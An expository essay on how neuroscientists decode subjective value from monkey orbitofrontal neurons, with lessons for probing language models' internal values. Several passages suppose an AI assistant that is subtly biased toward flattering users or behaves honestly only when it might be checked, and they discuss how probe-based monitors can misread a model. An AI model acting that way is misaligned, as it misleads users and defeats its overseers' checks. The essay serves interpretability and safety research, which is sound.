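# Decoding value signals in brains, and what it suggests about reading values from neural networks

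## What it means to read a value from a brain or a network

Neuroeconomics is the branch of neuroscience that studies how brains choose between options. Researchers record brain activity while a person or an animal chooses between, for example, two drinks, and look for activity that rises and falls with how much the chooser wants each one. They infer how much an option is worth to a particular chooser from that chooser's choices, and call this quantity subjective value. Since the late 1990s, they have found signals that track subjective value in many parts of the brain, most famously in two areas of the frontal lobe. A statistical model trained on the recordings can often estimate an option's value from the activity alone. Researchers now try something similar with language models, the artificial neural networks behind chatbots.

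The interest on the AI side is practical. Suppose a company trains an assistant to give honest answers, and the training also gives it a slight bias toward answers that users enjoy hearing. Honest and pleasing answers coincide most of the time, so tests of the assistant's behavior could miss the bias for months. The assistant has no list of values to inspect, only billions of numbers that training adjusted bit by bit. The question is whether researchers could still detect the bias by examining the assistant's internals.

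Behavior and written reasoning are both becoming less informative about a system's values, which leaves the activity inside the network as the remaining evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behavioral success becomes a weaker sign of alignment (a system's having the goals its developers intended) as systems grow more capable, because good behavior also serves many wrong objectives. As for written reasoning, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out.

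Reading a value from that activity means finding an attitude, not just a concept. A network can represent flattery in great detail without favoring it, just as a doctor can know a lot about smoking without approving of it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls the attempt to find attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, rather than just concepts like *cat* or *election*, "propositional interpretability".

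Brains pose the same difficulty as networks, since nothing in a brain is labeled "value" either. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) says both fields must explain how mechanisms spread over many parts produce complex behavior, and warns that even the complete wiring map of a tiny worm did not explain how the worm behaves. Yet neuroscientists did find neurons in monkeys whose firing tracked the worth of the juices on offer, which makes brains look like an encouraging precedent. Network researchers have even borrowed the vocabulary. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) names two groups of units "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" after their supposed counterparts in the brain. These names are only as informative as the brain evidence behind them, which neuroscientists still debate.

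### Where and how neuroscientists look

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies on the underside of the frontal lobe, just above the eye sockets. It responds to rewards and to cues that predict them, and researchers found the value-tracking neurons in monkeys there. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, next to the OFC, and human brain scans regularly show value signals in it. The border between the two is loose, and Stott and Redish (2015) note in *Representations of Value in the Brain* that some papers use the names interchangeably. They also list value-related activity well outside both areas, including in the part of the cortex that first handles vision.

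To record from a single neuron, an experimenter lowers a thin electrode into the brain until its tip sits beside a cell and counts the cell's electrical pulses. The timing is precise to about a millisecond. But the method requires surgery, so most of the data come from animals. Even a large experiment samples only a tiny fraction of the cells in an area.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain. It measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and these changes lag behind neural activity by several seconds. One voxel usually holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Some OFC neurons fire more for better options while others fire less, so their value signals can partly cancel in a scan.

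Researchers who study networks have an easier job than those who study brains. They can read every activation (a number the network computes while processing an input), rerun the same input as many times as they want, and overwrite any activation.

### Three things that "distributed values" can mean

People often say that brains and networks hold their values in a distributed way, which can mean three quite different things. Each poses a different problem for a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a quantity from recorded activity.

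In the most favorable case, a single value variable is spread over many neurons. No single neuron encodes the value reliably, but a weighted sum over the whole group does, much as averaging fifty bad thermometers gives a good temperature reading. The value already exists as a quantity in the system, and the decoder only has to combine the neurons' signals to recover it.

A brain might instead contain several systems, each with its own valuation. Stott and Redish describe a broad body of work supporting this picture, in which separate decision systems select actions by different algorithms. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* examines whether a common currency resolves conflicts between these systems. A common currency is a single scale on which a brain or network represents the value of unlike options so that they can be compared. The paper concludes that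 one currency probably does not arbitrate between the systems, although some of them may use a currency of their own. A decoder could then read one system's valuation accurately while another system controlled behavior. In the assistant's case, the readout might rank the honest answer first, but a separate mechanism might control the response whenever a user sounds upset.

A brain or network may also have no value variable, only a policy, which is a rule that maps situations to actions. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give an example from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards. Four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner strengthens an action when the result is better than expected and weakens it when the result is worse. It can end up with action tendencies of 0,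 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but you can't tell from those four numbers that the fourth action yields just as much juice or that the second yields more than the first.

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that in humans and other animals, some value lies in how the mind divides up possibilities. Similarly, an assistant could have internal categories that do not separate "the user is convinced" from "the user is right". Its judgment would then lean toward persuasion, but no value variable would show this.

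Even a good decoder can't simply tell these situations apart, because a policy can produce signals that look like values. Partway through learning, in Hayden and Niv's example, the four tendencies might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. Those numbers correlate with the drops of juice at about 0.67, so an experimenter who recorded them without knowing the learning rule could report a value signal in good faith. The problem is not limited to this example. Experimenters infer subjective value from choices, so anything that influences the choices will correlate with it, including attention, a habit or a half-formed plan to move the left hand. Decoding works well when one variable really is spread over many neurons, but its success there is little evidence that some other system has such a variable.

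In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers who probe a network for goals assume that goals can be listed and specified one by one. It is unclear, for example, how a probe would separate the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under an hour. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that when we attribute a goal to a system, we only describe how well a formal model fits it. This conclusion seems stronger than the practical question requires, since a developer who worries about flattery can compare a flattering answer with a blunt one without a complete inventory of goals. But fine distinctions are still a problem for such a developer. A readout for "prefers honest answers" would agree with a readout for "prefers honest answers when somebody might check" on nearly every example in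 an ordinary test set.

### From choices to numbers

A decoder needs a target to predict, and the target comes from choices. Take an assistant that repeatedly picks between three tasks, two at a time: fixing a bug, writing a poem and filling in a form. Suppose it picks the bug over the poem 73% of the time, and the poem over the form 73% of the time. A researcher can summarize this with utilities, numbers assigned so that higher ones go with preferred options. One common rule for turning utilities *u* into choice probabilities is

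P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

With utilities of 2 for the bug, 1 for the poem and 0 for the form, each gap of 1 gives the observed 73%. The gap between the bug and the form is 2, so under the same rule the assistant should pick the bug about 88% of the time. If it does, these three utilities summarize all its choices. With thousands of options, a computer searches in the same way for the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a variant used in recent studies of language models, in which each option has an average utility and a spread, to allow for wavering.

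Adding 10 to every utility leaves all the predictions unchanged, so choices of this kind show only differences in utility, not whether the assistant likes all three tasks or dislikes all three. Sometimes no utilities fit the choices at all. If the assistant prefers the bug to the poem, the poem to the form, and the form to the bug, the bug's utility would have to be higher than itself. Hayden and Niv point out that a chooser who follows a simple rule of thumb can consistently make circular choices like these.

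A utility scale that fits a set of choices perfectly still describes only the choices, not how they were produced. Economists have mostly accepted this limit. Hayden and Niv cite Milton Friedman's example of a billiards player who makes shots as if he were an expert in geometry, though he may know none. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Chandra Sripada, separates two claims that both go by the name "common currency". The claim in economics is that a single utility scale can represent a set of consistent preferences. Sripada calls this "representational", which is easily confused with representations in the brain. "Axiomatic common currency" is a safer label, because the scale follows from axioms about consistent choice and leaves the mechanism open. The claim in cognitive science is that there is a mechanistic common currency, an internal value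 signal that helps produce the choice. The assistant's three utilities establish at most the axiomatic kind, and establishing the mechanistic kind would require evidence from inside the system.

Sripada also distinguishes value signals used in making a choice from those used in learning, a difference that is easy to miss in a recording. In the actor-critic, a well-known learning scheme, a "critic" learns the state value, which is the total future reward to expect from the present situation. The gap between the critic's prediction and what happened is used to adjust the policy of a separate "actor", which chooses actions from that policy alone. An experimenter who decoded the critic would have found a real value signal that shaped the chooser's habits over time but plays no part in the current choice.

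### The linear decoder

Most of the work on brains and networks alike relies on one simple tool. Neuroscientists call it a linear decoder and network researchers usually call it a linear probe. It computes

estimated value = w·x + b

Here *x* is the list of recorded numbers, one per neuron or activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying each recorded number by its weight and adding the results. If three neurons fire 10, 4 and 7 times a second, the weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0, and the constant is −0.5, then the estimate is 2 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.1. The third neuron doesn't affect the estimate. The second lowers it by firing faster, as expected for the OFC neurons that fire more when value is lower.

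To train the decoder, a researcher records activity for many options whose utilities are already known from choices, then fits the weights that bring the decoder's estimates closest to those utilities. A language model has thousands of activations per input, and a decoder with more weights than training options can typically match any list of targets exactly, even random numbers. Researchers therefore usually penalize large weights, and they always need to test the decoder on options left out of training. A stricter test leaves out a whole category, for example by training the decoder on tasks about cooking, sport and history and then testing how well it ranks tasks about mathematics.

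Testing a decoder on held-out items rules out memorized answers, but the decoder may still be reading a description rather than a value. If a person likes sweet things, a decoder that reads sweetness will predict that person's choices among new desserts very well. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with an ice cream, which a system may represent as cold, a description, or as good, an evaluation. To tell which of the two a decoder reads, the experimenter needs a case where the description stays the same and the evaluation changes, such as the same dessert before and after a large meal.

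### Decodable is not the same as used

If a decoder works on new items and new categories, the system contains the information, but this doesn't show that the system uses it. Researchers found examples of this distinction in brains before they found them in networks. Stott and Redish note that neurons in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fire according to an animal's location even in tasks the animal can perform without an intact hippocampus. An experimenter could therefore decode the animal's position from cells that the task does not need.

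The clearest demonstration comes from a very small network. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the kind of network behind chatbots, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the network must identify the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. Probes could also read how many brackets were open at each point (the depth) and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting. Erasing the depth information that the probe had found did not reduce accuracy on widely separated pairs in the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single link through which the network retrieves the right opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one.

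Depth may still be useful to the network, since further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the depth and distance signals help determine where it looks back to. But the experiment shows that nobody could have predicted the pattern from the probes, because they read all of these quantities.

The gap also appears in larger models and in matters closer to safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took an existing probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, Google's language model. They split the activations into thousands of simpler features and ranked these twice, once by how closely they line up with the probe and once by how strongly the model's own "True" or "False" answer responds to them. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing features that appeared on both lists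 flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. Removing the probe-only features did have a large effect on the probe's own reading, so anyone monitoring the model through that probe could see a large change while most of the answers stayed the same.

Probes can learn things by themselves, so a probe may score well on a grammatical property because it has memorized which words have it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard precaution, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and test how well the probe learns those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. The control task helps detect probes that are too powerful,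 but it cannot show that the network relies on the information a probe finds.

Failing to decode a value also doesn't show that a network isn't using it, so an assistant might be aiming to flatter even if a probe found no sign of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. At some positions in the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet swapping in activity from another image changed the network's answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count clearly at the same positions, but swapping the activity there no longer affected the answer. Linear probes also look only for weighted sums of activity, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that when one fails, the information may simply take some other form.

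### Four tests for a value signal

Claims to have read a value, in a monkey or in a language model, differ enormously in what stands behind them. Four questions sort them out:

1. Does the readout predict choices on new items, and preferably on new kinds of items?
2. Does it survive a change of context? Context means everything that can vary while the option stays the same, such as the other options, the goal, the way of asking or, for a language model, the persona it has instructions to play.
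3. Does it follow the chooser's valuation when that changes? A monkey that has drunk its fill of apple juice stops choosing it, and the signal for apple juice ought to drop.
4. Does manipulating the signal alter choices? In a brain this can mean electrical stimulation. In a network it usually means steering, which is adding a chosen direction to the activations to see how behavior changes.

Gilg and colleagues applied most of these criteria to a "preference vector" in two language models. They required the vector to predict choices across tasks and contexts, to change when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and to shift choices when used to steer the model.

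The questions about context and changed valuation can seem to conflict. When a model plays a villain, the readout for a task should change if the model's choices change, and stay steady if they don't. The experimenter therefore has to collect fresh choices in every new context, which takes a lot of work, and many studies collect them in only one. This test matters most for the flattering assistant, whose flaw shows only in conversations where the honest answer differs from the pleasant one.

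Manipulating a signal provides the best evidence that it takes part in choosing, but does not establish that the signal is a value. For example, stimulation that makes a monkey reach left will also change what it picks if the grape juice is on the left. Williams similarly argues that recent studies of pleasure-like and pain-like states in language models show that these states affect behavior, but do not separate pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgments or role-play. An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by checking that a manipulation favoring one item makes that item chosen more often wherever it appears and whatever the alternative. If a signal is used only for learning, manipulating it will change later choices but not the present one, so an experiment that stops after one trial would miss its effect.

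## Neurons in monkeys choosing between juices

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad made value neurons famous with an experiment published in *Nature* in 2006. They recorded from single neurons in the OFC while monkeys chose repeatedly between two juices. On each trial, colored squares appeared on the left and right of a screen. Their color showed the kind of juice, and their number showed the amount. The monkey chose by moving its eyes to one side and then received that juice.

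Monkeys can't rate drinks on a scale, so the researchers worked out values from trade-offs. Suppose a monkey nearly always takes one unit of juice A over one unit of juice B, rarely takes it over three units of B, and splits its choices evenly when offered one A against two B. That last offer is the indifference point, where one A is worth two B to this monkey. Researchers find this point by fitting an S-shaped curve to the choices and reading off where it crosses 50%. This method assumes that value grows in proportion to the amount, as Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) make clear in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*.

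Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 neurons in two monkeys and compared many quantities that might explain the firing. Three of them explained the activity significantly better than the others, which included the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. Each of the three has its own type of cell:

- An offer value cell tracks the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it.
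- A chosen value cell tracks the value of whatever the monkey chooses.
- A chosen juice cell signals which juice the monkey chose, regardless of the amount. Early papers call it a "taste" cell.

Take the monkey for which one A is worth two B, and offer it one A against three B. Measured in units of B, the offer values are 2 and 3, so the monkey usually takes the three B, and the chosen value is 3. An offer value cell for A would signal 2, and an offer value cell for B would signal 3. A chosen value cell would also signal 3, and the chosen juice cells would signal "B". The same monkey facing other offers would give the following pattern:

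| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value A cell | Offer value B cell | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 1B | A | 2 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 1A or 2B | A or B equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | whichever it took |
| 1A or 3B | B | 2 | 3 | 3 | B |
| 2A or 3B | A | 4 | 3 | 4 | A |

Offer value cells are weaker evidence of a value signal than their name suggests. As long as the monkey's tastes don't change, the value of juice A rises with the amount of juice A, so a neuron that registered only the amount would look the same. Chosen value cells are stronger evidence. If a monkey values one drop of A as much as two drops of B, these cells fire equally whichever it takes, although the second drink is twice as large. Their firing must therefore reflect the monkey's own exchange rate between the juices. But the chosen value depends on the choice, so these cells seem unlikely to determine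 it. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* treats offer value as the input to the decision, and chosen value and chosen juice as its outputs. Finding both inputs and outputs in one area suggests that the comparison happens there, an idea that researchers have since tested with electrical stimulation.

### Left, right and other species

An offer value cell for apple juice fired in the same way whether the apple juice was on the left or the right, and a chosen value cell fired in the same way whichever direction the monkey had to look. This rules out a partly formed plan to move as the source of the signal.

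Some later results seemed to conflict with this. Tsujimoto and colleagues found OFC neurons whose firing at the end of a trial depended on whether the monkey had chosen the left or the right target. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the two targets in that task differed only in location, so firing that depended on the chosen option would look the same as firing that depended on the chosen side. This is a fair reply, but it makes their claim hard to refute with tasks whose options differ only in location.

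Rodent brains seem to represent these choices differently from monkey brains. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found the same groups of cells in mice choosing between juices, but the signals were tied to positions instead of to particular juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that in rats, separate groups of neurons encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, with no sign that the OFC combines them into one value. *Neural coding of choice and outcome are modulated by uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers decoded which side a rat chose and whether it got a reward. Decoding accuracy varied with the rat's behavioral strategy in the OFC, but not in a nearby motor area. If related mammals can organize the same kind of choice so differently, there is little reason to expect a language model to organize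 it as a monkey does.

In monkeys, though, the finding extends well beyond juice. Roesch and Olson found that larger amounts and longer delays push the firing of OFC neurons in opposite directions, as expected if the neurons combine the two into one value. Watson and Platt let male macaques give up some juice to see pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC neurons tracked the value that this trade-off implied. Rolls's encyclopedia article *The Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2025) lists taste, touch, texture and facial expressions among the things whose reward value the area represents. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also reported that the signal for one juice did not depend on which other juice was on offer, although neurons do rescale their firing to the range of values in a session.

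### Bundles of two juices

Most options outside a laboratory are mixtures, like a meal or a job. A neuron that tracks value should respond to the value of the whole mixture. Wolfram Schultz's group at Cambridge tested this in monkeys in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019). Each option was a bundle of two juices, and two bars on a screen showed the amounts. The monkey received both juices in the bundle it chose.

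In one test, a monkey gave up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice to gain 0.3 ml of grape juice. Many such trades trace out an indifference curve on a graph of the two amounts. The monkey values every bundle, or combination of the two juices, on one curve equally, and it values bundles on higher curves more. A neuron that tracks value should fire about equally for all the bundles on one curve, however different the mixtures. Its firing should also change steadily from one curve to the next, even when the better bundle contains less of one juice.

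In the simplest version of the task, the alternative to the bundle was nothing. Of 325 neurons that responded to the task, 139 followed the monkey's indifference curves, 98 by firing more for better bundles and 41 by firing less. Another 68 changed their firing both between curves and along them, so they distinguished between bundles that the monkey valued equally. These 68 are about a third of the 207 neurons in the two groups. When both options contained juice, 152 neurons followed the curves and 57 did not. A separate set of 144 neurons responded to the amount of only one of the two juices.

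The count of 139 deserves some caution. To qualify, a neuron had to show no statistically significant difference between bundles on the same curve, and a noisy neuron meets that requirement more easily than a precise one. Stronger evidence comes from bundles that Pastor-Bernier and colleagues had not used to draw the neurons' curves. More than 90% of 585 responses to these bundles fell where the curves predicted, within the margin of error. On average, the exchange rate between the juices implied by the neurons' firing matched the one implied by the monkeys' choices, but for individual neurons the correlation between the two was only about 0.37.

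The recordings also complicate the list of three cell types. Among the 152 neurons that followed the curves when both options contained juice, 51 tracked the value of the chosen bundle regardless of the alternative, and 39 tracked the value of the bundle that the monkey turned down. Smaller groups tracked the sum of the two values or the difference between them. Offer value cells could not appear in these results, because both bundles contained the same two juices and so neither had a fixed identity that a neuron could link to a value. Adding a third bundle preserved the ordering in 30 of 56 neurons tested, which responded more strongly to the monkey's favorite than to a rival both with and without the third bundle on the screen. Barretto-García, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa (2024), in *Neuronal activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between three options*, have since recorded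 neurons during choices between three options that vary on three dimensions, rather than the usual two-way choice.

### When a juice loses its appeal

Those experiments did not try to change the monkeys' preferences. For 163 neurons, Schultz's group excluded the trials after the animal had drunk enough for its preferences to shift. So the neurons could have learned a fixed response to each display over long training. The group's next experiment used the shift in preferences to test this.

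Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, measured monkeys' exchange rates between juices repeatedly as the monkeys kept drinking. In one session, 0.3 ml of grape juice was at first worth 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice. As the session went on, the monkey needed more and more blackcurrant juice alongside the same 0.3 ml of grape before it would treat the bundle as equal to the original reference, because grape juice had lost more value than blackcurrant. Over 74,659 choices by two monkeys, water and strawberry, mango and apple juice also lost more value than blackcurrant, and only peach juice lost less.

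The monkeys' licking provided similar evidence that did not rely on their choices. In one monkey's test sessions, licking in anticipation of grape juice fell steadily as the monkey drank, while licking for blackcurrant juice barely changed.

The neurons' chosen value responses shifted in line with the monkeys' new indifference curves. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, Wolfram Schultz's short summary of the work, describes the responses to the bundles flattening along with the curves as grape juice lost its appeal. A neuron that only registered amounts of juice, or the height of the bars on the screen, would have kept responding as before. This is the best evidence in this line of work that the signal tracks what the juice is worth to the monkey. But it concerns only relative value. If drinking had reduced the appeal of both juices equally, the exchange rate would not have changed and the method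 would have missed the loss.

Critchley and Rolls (1996) had already found a simpler version of this result. They fed monkeys until they were full, and seven of nine OFC neurons that responded to food odors then responded less to the odor of the food the animal had just eaten. The later experiment measured how much value each juice had lost and compared the neurons' responses with that loss.

### Reading a single decision

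All of these results come from averaging many repetitions of the same trial, so they can't show what happens during one decision. A single neuron is usually too noisy to show it either, so researchers train a decoder on many neurons recorded at once.

In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Rich and Wallis (2016) taught monkeys to associate pictures with rewards at four levels of value (0.05 to 0.30 ml for juice). They used trials with a single picture to train a classifier, a decoder that sorts neural activity into categories instead of estimating a number, to tell the four levels apart. They then ran it moment by moment while the monkey decided between two pictures.

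The readout switched rapidly back and forth between the levels of the two pictures on the screen. The monkey tended to decide quickly when the level of the picture it went on to choose dominated, and to take longer when the readout kept returning to the other picture's level. This looks a lot like deliberation, with the brain evaluating one option and then the other.

This is why reading a system's values from a single snapshot can mislead. A decoder could work perfectly at a given instant and still output the value of an option the chooser is about to reject. The same could happen with a language model that represents the value of a flattering answer before giving an honest one.

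Vincent McGinty and Shira Lupkin studied why monkeys choose inconsistently between options of equal value. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the monkeys chose between objects on a screen worth one to five drops of juice, and the researchers often paired two objects that looked different but were worth the same amount. Fluctuations in the value decoded from many neurons at once accounted for part of the variation in the monkeys' choices between such pairs. Since both objects were worth the same number of drops, the decoder was picking up something else related to the choice. Attention is a possible explanation, because an object that the monkey happens to attend to might both produce a stronger signal and be chosen more often.

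A decoder trained on choices might also fail to separate value from the choice itself. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons while monkeys weighed costs against benefits. They found that one weighted combination of neurons tracked value and a separate one tracked the choice, although the same neurons can contribute to both.

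*Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* describes an experiment with gambles, based on the continuity axiom from economic theory. Under this axiom, if a monkey prefers a large drink to a medium one and a medium one to a small one, then some gamble between the large and small drinks should be exactly as good to it as getting the medium drink for certain. The researchers found these equivalences from the monkeys' choices and compared them with the activity of neurons. Individual neurons mostly matched the monkeys' valuations poorly, but their average matched well, so a single value variable seems to be spread over many neurons here.

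### Value, or just which picture it is

Any classifier like Rich and Wallis's could appear to decode value even if OFC neurons didn't represent it. A picture that always predicts 0.30 ml of juice differs from one that predicts 0.05 ml in its appearance and in what the monkey expects to taste, as well as in its value. Suppose each picture evoked an arbitrary pattern of OFC activity that didn't represent value. The classifier would still learn which pattern goes with which label, and the experimenter, who supplied the labels, would interpret its output as value. The output would even alternate during decisions as the monkey thought about one picture and then the other.

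Giving several pictures the same value makes it harder for a decoder to rely on picture identity but doesn't prevent it, since a decoder with enough neurons can fit arbitrary labels. Even a decoder that works on new pictures may be detecting the predicted outcome rather than its value. In McGinty and Lupkin's task, two different objects worth three drops both predict three drops of juice.

A decoder could find plenty of information about juice identity in the OFC. Chosen juice cells signal the kind of juice regardless of the amount, and in the bundle experiment 144 neurons each responded to only one juice. Human brain scans also suggest that the OFC represents the identity of a reward. Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues, in *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex*, relied on the fact that a brain area usually responds less when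 what it represents is repeated. They linked each food to two visual cues and controlled for how much the foods were worth. The OFC's responses still reflected which food a cue predicted.

The bundle experiment provides the most direct evidence that the decoded signal reflects value rather than displays or tastes. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues trained decoders to distinguish bundles from the neurons' activity. The decoders were right more than 80% of the time for bundles on different indifference curves, even when the better bundle had less of one juice, but did no better than chance for different mixtures on the same curve. A decoder relying on displays or tastes should have distinguished those mixtures.

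That result is less decisive than it sounds, because the main analysis used neurons selected for *not* responding differently to equally good mixtures. The researchers repeated the analysis with unselected neurons, and the decoder again did no better than chance at telling these mixtures apart. This is slightly strange, because an unselected sample should include some neurons that respond to only one juice, and those neurons carry information about the mixture. The decoder may have been too weak to detect differences that were there.

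Satiety is better evidence, since the display and the juice stay the same while the value changes. A signal for the juice's identity alone wouldn't follow a monkey's falling interest in grape juice, as OFC neurons do. So there is strong evidence that the OFC contains a value signal, at least in monkeys making choices like these. It is less clear that Rich and Wallis's classifier decoded that signal rather than the identity of the options, but their finding that activity switches between the two options would hold in either case.

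Combining the two experiments would help show whether a classifier decodes value or juice identity. Researchers could train a classifier on pictures for two juices while the monkey is thirsty, let it drink its fill of one, and then run the classifier again without retraining. If the classifier decodes value, its output for the pictures of that juice should fall. If it decodes identity, it should keep giving those pictures the same labels.

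## Value signals that shift with the other options on offer

The satiety experiments changed how much a monkey wanted a juice. An experimenter can also change only the alternatives, keeping the juice and the monkey's thirst the same. If a neuron signals what the juice is worth, its firing should then stay the same. Two well-known experiments that tested this had opposite results.

In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported that many OFC neurons responded to a food differently depending on which other food was on offer. On each trial, a picture indicated which of two foods the monkey would receive for touching a lever, and the same two foods alternated for a block of trials. The monkeys liked raisins best, then apple, then cereal. One neuron fired in anticipation of apple when the other food in the block was cereal, but not when it was raisins. Of 65 neurons that distinguished between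 foods, 40 depended on the pairing. Of these, 27 fired more for the food the monkey preferred and 13 for the other. In *Relative reward processing in primate striatum*, Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz found similar shifts in nearly half of the neurons they studied in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in reward and movement.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found the opposite in a 2008 *Nature Neuroscience* paper. They had monkeys choose among three juices, offered two at a time, and recorded 557 neurons over 124 sessions (Padoa-Schioppa, *Choices, Values and Neurons*, 2010). The neurons' firing did not depend on whether juice B was offered with juice A or juice C (Harvard Gazette, *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics*, 2007), a property neuroscientists call menu invariance.

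Menu invariance matters because it is linked to consistent choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that a chooser who follows values can make circular choices (A over B, B over C, and C over A) only if an option's value changes with the alternative. If values don't depend on the menu, the exchange rates between juices must also be consistent with one another. If one unit of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one of A should be worth six of C.

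### Blocks and shuffled trials

The two experiments differed in what the monkeys could expect from one trial to the next. Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair of foods for a block of many trials, so apple was the better food throughout one block and the worse food throughout another. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad shuffled the pairs of juices from trial to trial and adjusted the amounts so that the values on offer covered largely the same range for every pair. *Adaptation of Reward Sensitivity in Orbitofrontal Neurons* (Kobayashi, Pinto de Carvalho and Schultz, 2010) suggests that neurons might adjust slowly to the range of rewards. The responses of such neurons would change between Tremblay and Schultz's blocks but stay steady when the pairs are shuffled.

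Their own experiment varied the range on purpose. On each trial, one picture indicated whether the possible amounts of juice spanned a narrow range (0.20, 0.34 or 0.48 ml for one of the monkeys) or a wide one (0.06, 0.34 or 0.62 ml). Another picture then indicated the exact amount. One neuron fired between about 5 and 35 times a second in both conditions. Its firing rose by 100 spikes a second per extra milliliter in the narrow range, but by only 49 in the wide range, which was twice as large. A decoder calibrated on this neuron in the narrow range would read 0.62 ml in the wide range as roughly 0.48 ml.

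Most neurons were less flexible than that one. Of 149 responses that tracked the amount of juice, only 38 changed their slope significantly. Adaptation was more common when each condition lasted longer. In long blocks, which averaged about 28 trials, 39% of responses adapted. When the conditions switched unpredictably from trial to trial, 13% did, even though a picture indicated the condition every time. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai estimate that full adaptation takes at least 10 to 20 trials. The 2008 experiment therefore gave neurons little reason or time to adapt.

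Kobayashi and colleagues also suggest that the experiments may have sampled different kinds of neurons, since they found more adaptation in area 13 of the OFC than in two neighboring areas. This explanation seems weak because Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's original recordings came from in and around area 13, so if it were right, they should have found more adaptation, not less.

### Range adaptation

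Neuroscientists call this adjustment range adaptation. Padoa-Schioppa described it in 2009 for offer value cells, which track the value of one juice on offer, in sessions whose ranges of value differed by up to a factor of five. Padoa-Schioppa summarizes the result in one formula:

firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V / ΔV

Here *V* is the value of the juice on offer and ΔV is the range of values in the session. The constant c₀ is the firing rate for an offer worth nothing, and Δ is the difference in firing rate between the bottom and top of the range. Δ stays about the same from session to session, so when ΔV doubles, each unit of value changes the firing rate by about half as much.

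A hypothetical neuron has c₀ = 0 and Δ = 20 spikes a second. A researcher trains a decoder in a session where values run from 0 to 4, so the decoder learns that each unit of value adds 5 spikes a second. In the next session, values run from 0 to 8, so each unit adds only 2.5. An option worth 4 now produces 10 spikes a second, and the decoder estimates its value as 2.

The decoder still ranks the options correctly within each session, so a test confined to one session might not reveal the problem. But comparisons between sessions go wrong. The decoder gives a value of 3 for an option worth 3 in the narrow session, but only 2.5 for an option worth 5 in the wide session.

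This adjustment, called range adaptation, helps the animal detect small differences in value. A neuron's firing is noisy and has a maximum rate, so these differences are clearer when the neuron's whole firing range covers only the values currently available. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* that when neurons respond linearly to value, range adaptation maximizes the chooser's expected payoff.

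Range adaptation can occur in humans and artificial networks as well as in monkeys. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* reports evidence of it in brain scans, including in the vmPFC, while people chose between immediate and delayed payments. In *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt (2024) limited the response range of units in networks that compute the value of gambles. When the units adjusted themselves to lose less information, the networks' value signals adapted to the range of values on offer.

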